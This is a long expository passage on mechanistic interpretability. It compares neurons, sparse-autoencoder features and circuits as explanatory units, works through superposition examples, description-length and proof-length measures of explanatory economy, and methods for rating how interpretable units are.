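# Neurons, learned features and circuits as units for explaining and controlling neural networks

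## What neurons, learned features and circuits are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the layers' weights, often billions of them, and no engineer decides what any single weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs by studying its weights and the numbers passed between its layers. Many also want to use what they find to change a network's behaviour.

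Explaining and controlling a network both require units, which are parts small enough to describe one at a time. Neurons are part of the network's architecture. Learned features are directions that a second model finds when researchers train it on the network's activity. A circuit combines units of either kind to explain one behaviour. The choice of unit determines how many parts an explanation has and how much of the network's computation it leaves out.

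### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position. Every layer adds to that vector. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and m(i) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The running sum r is the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, and after the last layer the network converts it into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

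Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the classic MLP layer as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The layer multiplies the stream h by a matrix W₁ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ to each number separately, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W₂ to return to the length of the stream. Each number that σ produces is the activation of one neuron, and the neuron's column of W₂ is its output vector. Only the activation changes with the input. The MLP's contribution to the stream is therefore exactly the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus the constant b₂.

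The choice of where to measure neurons matters. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special directions in the layer's activation space, which researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes, since one could rotate its coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same network. Arora and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the "neurons". Those coordinates come after the output matrix, where nothing encourages individual axes to be meaningful.

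Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as a product:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, and w_gate and w_in are two of the neuron's weight vectors. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Suppose the gate projection is 3 and the input projection is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the stream. If the input projection is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate projection is −5, the activation is close to zero for any moderate input projection.

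The sign of the activation can therefore carry meaning. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose input weights detect the word "review". The neuron pushes the stream further in whichever direction it already leans, towards "review" or away from it. So it can make sense to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called signed neurons.

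### One neuron, several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images built to excite the neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shape that cats and cars share. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

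Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

InceptionV1 also contains an example that may explain why such neurons form. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network does not need a separate neuron for cars in that layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into the superposition hypothesis, under which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.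 "Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A learned feature is only a candidate for such a property, produced by a second model.

### Three features in two neurons

A small case shows how the storage works. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, take a layer of two neurons and three features, the colours red, green and blue, with these directions:

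red (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2), blue (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1 and any two are 120 degrees apart, so their inner product is −½. The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the colours present, each scaled by the colour's strength. A colour's readout is the inner product of the activation with that colour's direction, passed through the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. This is the readout in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with the bias term set to zero.

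| Colours present at strength 1 | Activation of the two neurons | Inner products (red, green, blue) | Readout after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| red and green | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one colour is present, the other two readouts receive interference of −½, which ReLU removes, so the readout is perfect. When two are present, each lowers the other's readout by half a unit, so the readout shows the right colours at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and white becomes indistinguishable from black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red of strength ⅓ produces exactly the same activation as a salmon made of full red with ⅔ each of green and blue. The activation determines the colour only if at most two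 colours are ever present.

Packing is better than dropping a colour only if colours rarely occur together. Suppose each colour is present with probability p, independently of the others. The packed layer's expected squared error is 3p²(1−p) × ½ from cases with two colours plus p³ × 3 from the case with three, which comes to 1.5p²(1+p). A dedicated layer instead gives red and green a neuron each, drops blue, and always guesses blue's average value, for an expected squared error of p(1−p). The two errors are equal at p = ⅓. At p = 0.5, packing is worse, with an error of 0.56 against the dedicated layer's 0.25. At p = 0.01, the packed layer's error is about 0.00015 and the dedicated layer's is 0.0099, some 65 times as much. Packing does better for rare features because it causes errors only when features occur together, which happens much less often than the dropped feature occurs.

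Gradient descent finds such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the nonlinear readout, a ReLU, the network in the same experiment never stores more features than it has dimensions.

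Because of superposition, neither neuron in the example's colour layer has a single meaning. The first is 1 for red and −½ for either green or blue. The second is 0 for red, +0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue, although splitting it by sign would happen to separate green from blue.

Directions are less crowded in a real layer than in the two-dimensional example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a lower bound on the largest overlap among n unit directions in d dimensions, √((n−d)/(d(n−1))). For three directions in a plane the bound is ½, which the colours attain. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions it is only about 0.04. The number of features present at once and the method of reading them are what limit such a layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the known results. A single linear map that must recover every combination needs a layer whose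 width grows almost with the square of the number of features present. A search for the sparsest matching combination can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. Such a search would recover both colours at full strength in the red-and-green case above.

### An observation and one of its explanations

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two neurons represent two features along directions that are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap or outnumber the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features and by whether a decoder can recover them, without mentioning neurons.

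Bricken and colleagues construct an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four kinds of context, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for A alone, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction thus favours the polysemantic neuron, even without overlapping directions. A unit might also track one coherent thing for which people have no word, since "seemingly unrelated" is a human judgement.

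If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, there are no more features than neurons, and a change of coordinates will expose them. If the features are in superposition, they outnumber the neurons, and an explanation needs a much longer list of units. Barez and colleagues consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis that has not been established. They add that the main method for extracting features can return readable ones even without superposition, so finding readable features does not show that superposition is present.

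### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

That method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rests on the assumption that every activation vector of a layer is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training finds this list, which is called the dictionary. The number of directions in the dictionary is its width.

The work of Bricken and colleagues on a small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons serves as an example. They ran text through the network and collected 8 billion activation vectors x, each with 512 entries. An encoder turns x into one number per dictionary entry, f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), where the W and b terms are weights to be learned. In the dictionary they studied most closely f has 4,096 entries. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

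x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the space of the 512 neurons, and fᵢ is the activation of learned feature i. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the directions so as to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

averaged over the data, while the network under study stays as it is. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on activity, and without it the SAE could copy x using hundreds of features at a time. A larger λ leaves fewer features on and makes the reconstruction worse, so every SAE sits at some chosen point of this trade-off. The usual measure of sparsity is the active count, written L0, which is the number of features that are on for one token.

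The SAE's penalty adds up feature strengths instead of counting active features, because a count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and stretching every d to match, without making anything sparser. Penalizing strength also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features that are present. Two newer designs avoid this problem: a Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, below which the feature stays off.

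The loss has no term for human meaning or for what the network does with x afterwards. People or language models name each feature later by looking at the text on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that are irrelevant to the network's function, and they intervened on the network to check.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes a single intermediate state. A transcoder is itself a very wide MLP whose hidden units are the features, with only a few active at a time. Like a neuron, each feature has weights that read from the residual stream and a fixed output vector that is added back to it. In a cross-layer transcoder,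 a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. SAEs and transcoders both reconstruct their targets only approximately, which leaves an error term that neurons don't have.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A network's computation forms a graph in which earlier units influence later ones. A circuit is a small part of that graph that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units, each usually at a particular token position, and its edges are the influences between them. In their work on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues allowed a node to be either a neuron or a direction that combines several neurons. Arora and colleagues allow neurons or SAE features, and other researchers use larger nodes, such as whole attention heads.

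A circuit is made of neurons or learned features, so it is not a third alternative to them. One can ask whether a circuit made of neurons is smaller or more accurate than one made of learned features for the same behaviour, but it makes little sense to ask whether circuits are better than neurons.

The standard test of a circuit is ablation, which means setting a unit to zero or to its average activation and seeing what changes. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, which is a reason to prefer the average. Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For example, after the prompt "The parents", the network should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the difference between the two logits measures the behaviour. If the difference is 4 in the intact network, 0 with every unit ablated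 and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0), or 0.75. The reverse test ablates only the circuit and checks that the behaviour disappears. If it persists, other parts of the network can also produce it.

Ablation gives limited causal evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that it establishes the effect of one kind of edit on the prompts tested, but does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located. Steering, in which researchers set, scale or add activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, has a similar limit. Success shows that the unit can be used to change the behaviour, but not that the network normally relies on it.

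### From neurons to dictionaries

Researchers began with single neurons because they were readily available to inspect. Barez and colleagues recount that by 2016, people reading through the activations of recurrent language networks by hand had found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and negation. This style of work reached its high point in 2020 with Olah and colleagues. After spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. They saw polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle that might still be overcome.

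Two years later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match clean features. The superposition hypothesis gave a reason to expect this. It also suggested a remedy, since mathematicians had long known how to recover sparse combinations from fewer measurements than unknowns.

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the remedy to their 512-neuron layer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The 4,096-feature dictionary contained a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was equivalent, and the one whose activity matched the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Human raters also found the learned features easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024 researchers had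 trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters, and learned features became the preferred unit. Researchers including Arora and colleagues now contest that preference, citing evidence from 2026 that they can describe a model's behaviour just as sparsely with neurons.

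## How the economy of an explanation is measured

Whether neurons describe a model as sparsely as learned features depends on what one counts. Arora and colleagues count the units in a circuit and find that neurons do. Other researchers count the units in the whole dictionary, the units active on each token, the bits needed to write down an explanation, or the steps in a proof built on it. These counts can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It is also possible to score well on any of them with an explanation that explains little or nothing, and such cases help show what the count leaves out.

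### The explanation that is always available

Every output of a neural network has one complete explanation, which is a record of every arithmetic step from the input x to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the straightforward explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is correct in every detail and amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y, since anyone can check the steps. For Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with about four billion weights, the record contains billions of multiplications per token.

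Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the trace as an explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They tie understanding to compression because a person who understands a series of observations can regenerate it from something shorter. But they don't equate the two. A zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand. An explanation has to be both short and in a form that people can follow.

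### Counting units

The simplest measure is the total number of distinct units. It favors a small set of units that each apply to many inputs. By this measure, a layer's neurons score better than any dictionary wider than the layer, regardless of the data. But making the units bigger can lower the count. In episode 41 of the podcast *AXRP*, Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, described the extreme case, where the whole network is treated as a single unit. This gives a count of one without decomposing the network.

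The active count is a sensible measure for someone studying one token, who needs to look only at the units that are on. But it rewards the opposite habit, widening the dictionary, which can nearly always lower the count. Suppose a dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 4). Reconstructing it takes two features, with strengths 3 and 4, so the SAE's penalty on strengths is 7. If we add the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature at strength 5 reconstructs the same activation, so the active count falls to 1 and the penalty to 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that in a wide enough dictionary, it is globally optimal to give every data point its own direction, which makes the dictionary a copy of the dataset.

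Circuit size is the smallest number of units needed to reach a set level of faithfulness. Unlike the active count, it ignores units that switch on without affecting the output. But a circuit can be small because its nodes are large, as when each node is a whole layer, or because a search that picked units for one prompt left out much of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for the parts of a small language model that predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". One way of pruning left a graph of 14 parts. Removing two of them cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, so the graph was not arbitrary, but a fuller graph of the same prediction showed a much more complicated computation.

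### Description length

The minimum description length principle is an older idea from statistics. It prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state, once the bill includes whatever the explanation leaves out. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend, who will accept an error up to some tolerance ε. The sender transmits the feature activations for every token and, once, the decoder. The description length is the sum:

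DL = bits for the feature activations + bits for the decoder

An SAE is optimal for the tolerance ε if its loss stays below ε and no other SAE within that tolerance has a shorter description. The cost of the activations grows with the dataset while the cost of the decoder stays fixed, so on a large dataset the activations dominate. For them, Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rough upper bound per token:

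DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here L0 is the number of active features, B is the number of bits needed to record one activation strength, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one feature in a dictionary of width D. Each doubling of the width adds one bit per active feature, so a wider dictionary shortens the description only if it reduces the number of active features enough to offset the added bits.

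Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending activations from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 768 numbers in its residual stream. The first uses a published SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits for its name, which comes to 1,405 bits per token. The second sends all 768 numbers at 7 bits each, which takes 5,376 bits. The third, at the sparse extreme, uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one entry is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this option, but they appear to have multiplied the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the name, when their formula adds them. The sum is 2,006 bits. The SAE still uses the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin than the printed figures suggest, and partly because it captures only 93% of the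 variance, while the other two options lose nothing.

The corrected figure also points to a gap in the measure. The 1,999 bits encode a whole text, at about 16 bits per token. A friend with a copy of GPT-2 could run it on the text and recover every activation exactly. If the network may serve as the decoder, no SAE gives a code nearly as short, yet this code doesn't help the friend understand the network.

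Ayonrinde and colleagues close the gap with a second requirement, independent additivity. The explanation of a set of active features must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

If the meanings of features add up, someone who knows what each feature means also knows what they mean together. Otherwise a reader would have to study combinations, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs. An SAE has the right form for this, because its decoder adds one fixed vector for each active feature. GPT-2 used as a decoder does not, because the effect of one word depends on the others. The form guarantees only that the vectors add up, so people have to check whether the meanings do too. A layer's neurons also have this form, since their contributions add up in the same way.

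### Where sparsity and description length part ways

Wider dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small calculation in the style of Ayonrinde and colleagues shows how splitting can increase sparsity. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. With one dictionary entry for each feature, an average of 0.20 entries are active per token. A dictionary with separate entries for "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" reconstructs the activations just as well with an average of 0.19. Sparsity therefore always favours the split in this setup.

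Whether splitting the features shortens the description in bits depends on the data. Stating whether a feature of probability p is on takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average. The two plain features take 2H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per token, and the three split ones take 2H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.954, so the split makes the description slightly longer. But if A and B occur together on 9% of tokens and each occurs alone on only 1%, the split features take 0.598 bits against 0.938 for the plain ones, so giving the combination its own feature shortens the description.

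The two measures disagree in the other direction when concepts are nested. Suppose animals come up on 10% of tokens and half of those animals are birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" give an active count of 0.10 and take 0.573 bits. A scheme that states whether an animal is present and, if so, whether it is a bird has a higher active count, 0.15, but needs only 0.569 bits. Nesting saves just 0.004 bits here, but it raises the active count, which it can never lower.

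Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many different widths and numbers of active features, and kept those that had a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the activation strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, to about 5 bits each, and computed the description length. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and activation strengths made up most of their description length. Very wide, very sparse SAEs learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and most of their description length was used to identify which features were active. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

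This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The data were images of digits rather than language model activations, and strokes were judged by eye to be the right parts. The calculation also left out the bits needed to describe the decoder. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 features at 5 bits per number would add about 65 bits per image, and a wider one would add proportionally more. Counting these bits would push the optimum towards narrower dictionaries.

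Description length has an advantage over the active count because it can compare units of different kinds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions that switch on together. The active count can't settle this comparison, because a block holds several numbers. At a fixed level of error on activations from the image model DINOv3, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions did best.

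### One layer of Gemma in bits

The economy of an explanation can be measured in the same way for neurons and learned features. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes Top-k dictionaries of 262,144 features, with 64 active per token. The layer's MLP has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 signed neurons. A description of the MLP's output on a token could likewise use only the 64 signed neurons that matter most.

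Naming the active units means picking one set of 64 out of all possible sets of that size. This takes log₂ of the number of sets, which is about 620 bits for the signed neurons and 856 for the learned features. (Both figures are 296 bits lower than 64 × log₂ D, because the order of the names doesn't matter.) Naming the features takes 236 more bits because the dictionary is nearly 13 times as wide as the list of signed neurons. The two would take the same number of bits if only about 44 features were active.

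Names are only part of the message, however. If each strength takes 7 bits, as in the GPT-2 example, the totals are these:

| Units active on a token | Names (bits) | Strengths (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 of 20,480 signed neurons | 620 | 448 | 1,068 |
| 64 of 262,144 learned features | 856 | 448 | 1,304 |
| 48 of 262,144 learned features | 661 | 336 | 997 |
| 44 of 262,144 learned features | 611 | 308 | 919 |
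| 32 of 262,144 learned features | 458 | 224 | 682 |

With 48 active features, the dictionary's description is longer when only the names of the active units are counted but shorter in total, because using fewer units also means recording fewer strengths. Including strengths raises the break-even point from 44 active features to 51. All of these figures assume that every set of units is equally likely. A code that gave shorter names to common units would shorten both descriptions, by amounts that depend on how unevenly the units are used.

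The count so far leaves out the dictionary entries and the residual (the reconstruction error), which *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes alongside the sparse coefficients. Each entry in the Gemma dictionary is a vector of 2,560 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the full set of 262,144 entries takes 5.4 billion bits, whereas the neurons' output vectors are already in the network. If 32 active features were enough, the dictionary would save 386 bits per token, and would take about 14 million tokens to save as many bits as its entries take up. The dictionary would therefore add far more bits than it saves in a study of one prompt, but its size matters little in an account of the model's behaviour on billions of tokens.

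The residual can matter more to the total bit count than anything else. Suppose the leftover error looks like random noise spread evenly over the 2,560 dimensions. To reach the same fine precision, the worse description then needs more correction bits per dimension than the better one, by ½ log₂ of the ratio of their squared errors. A squared error that is 4% smaller reduces the correction by about 75 bits per token, which is more than the 71-bit difference between the 64 neurons and the 48 features in the table. So comparing bit counts makes little sense until the two descriptions reach the same error. How much the error matters also depends on what the recipient needs. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to refer either to the activations or to the network's predictions, and a large error in the activations may do little damage to the predictions.

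### Pricing the weights

A code for activations describes the results of a computation but not the weights that produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, measure economy in the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into components. Training pushes the components to sum to the original weights and to be individually simple, with only a few used on any one input.

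Each training step runs the network twice. After the first run, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. The second run uses only the k components with the largest estimates, and training adjusts them to reproduce the original output by themselves. APD measures simplicity by adding up the ranks of all the weight matrices in the active components, and a lower total counts as simpler. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has 2.4 million entries, but if its rank is one, it can be specified with only 3,840 numbers. The penalty on rank rules out Sharkey's trick of treating the whole network as a single component, since that component would have the highest rank possible.

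Filan questioned Sharkey about the choice to minimize the number of components used per input. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input uses only three components, but the whole explanation has six. Sharkey answered that the total matters too, and that averaging the training updates over many inputs should favour shared components. Filan said this answer seems to depend on the network having a true decomposition that the components can converge to. Sharkey was undecided on that question.

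APD required too much compute for anything beyond toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes APD's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses rank-one pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues scaled this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position. Specifying which 205 are needed takes about 1,440 bits, and the list covers the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

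Counting the components needed per input still allows the copy-of-the-dataset trick, in which one invents a separate component for every data point, tuned to give the right output there, and counts it as the only one needed. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the output stay nearly unchanged both when all the unneeded components are switched off together and when any selection of them is switched off, wholly or in part. During training, an adversary searches for the selection that does the most harm. Invented components fail this test because the ones left on add their own outputs and change the result. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different definition of "in use"). In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number in use grew roughly in proportion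 to the size of the dictionary.

They also compared economy under three definitions: active units per weight matrix, active units per MLP reconstruction, and total active parameters. No single count is obviously fair to both methods, because a transcoder feature and a rank-one piece of a matrix are different sorts of object. Their method gave a better trade-off than transcoders on all three counts, but much of the lead came from a difference in training objectives. Their pieces were trained to reproduce the network's final output, while each transcoder was trained to reproduce layer activations. When both methods were trained on matching objectives, theirs no longer had an advantage on all three counts.

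This way of measuring economy also has weaknesses. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. An adversary given 20 search steps can raise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to 0.83, and 320 steps can raise it to 40, which ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think the robustness should be much better, though they don't want it to be perfect, because an adversary can always combine small, harmless interference into a harmful total. More fundamentally, they concede that a short list of the weights in use is a proxy for a short account of the computation, and that nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is.

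### Length of proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of a model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. A proof about one of these models consists of a general argument and a computation that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in that computation.

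| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | nothing | none | 0% |
| Brute force | every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the network's division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | the full interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof repeats the full trace for all 16.8 million inputs. The shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The numbers' positions hardly matter. The cubic proof uses only part of this knowledge. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain related inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the original input, so the computation can skip most cases. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and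 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs also replace some of the exact matrices with simpler ones. They are 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but their guaranteed accuracy is another 25 percentage points lower.

Proof length and the strength of the guarantee must be considered together, since the null proof is the shortest and brute force gives the best guarantee. The combination is hard to cheat because the proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Some evidence suggests that better explanations give stronger guarantees even at equal proof length. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the attention pattern as if one direction accounted for all of it. Across the 151 models, the guarantee tended to be higher when this assumption was more accurate,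 although accuracy explained only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof with the clearest trend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

A rigorous proof must allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the most damaging way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Errors in a real network mostly cancel, but there may be no short argument that shows this. A correct explanation of a large, noisy model could therefore score close to zero. Because these toy models have no MLPs, the experiment cannot be used to compare neurons with learned features.

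### Whether a dictionary beats the network itself

Sceptics of learned features object that the original network is the shorter description if everything is counted. A transcoder with 262,144 features for Gemma's layer 22 has about 1.34 billion weights, while the MLP it describes has 79 million. Reconstruction errors can also make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Counting only the active parts can make the dictionary more economical, but the result then depends heavily on how one chooses to define a part and when it is active.

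Defenders of feature dictionaries reply that an explanation should describe everything the network does across a dataset, not its weights. If a network uses superposition, the same weights carry out different computations on different inputs, and a list of the weights does not show which computation runs on which input. A full record of this behavior is far larger than the network. A dictionary of reusable features can shorten the record, because a new text that combines familiar features can be described by their names and strengths alone. Using one dictionary entry per data point would not shorten it, since the dictionary would grow as fast as the data.

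The reply settles the comparison of weights, but it doesn't favour learned features over neurons. Neurons are reusable too, and the network already contains their output vectors. Comparing their economy still depends on how many active units each needs for the same error, which on the Gemma figures is about 51 features for every 64 signed neurons. The reply also doesn't address the shortest code, which is the text plus a copy of the network. Unlike that code, a dictionary or a list of neurons has parts that a person might understand one at a time, but counting bits can't establish that anyone does understand them.

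## Rating experiments on what a unit responds to

A short list of units is useful only if someone can tell what each unit responds to. To check this, researchers have people or language models study a unit, then test them on new examples. Learned features score higher than neurons in most of these experiments, often by a wide margin. The margin depends on which examples the raters see and how researchers score their answers.

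### Describing a unit or picking out its examples

In the more common design, a language model reads passages on which the unit is active and writes a short description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". A second model gets only this description and some new text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method, known as simulation scoring, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

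The correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A description that leads to the prediction 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 misses the last token but still scores 0.97. A description that leads to the prediction 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 captures only the last token and scores 0.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that take less compute because they need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on both tests. When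 people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

The tests can still give conflicting results for a single unit. One feature, described as URLs containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognizing that a marked link fits the description is much easier than predicting which part of the link activates the feature.

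The other design doesn't require a description of what the unit responds to. The rater studies examples on which the unit is active, then picks the new example that belongs with them or the one that doesn't. Raters may be able to do this even if they can't put the pattern into words. But they can also succeed by using a difference between the examples that has nothing to do with the unit.

### The first ratings, in 2023

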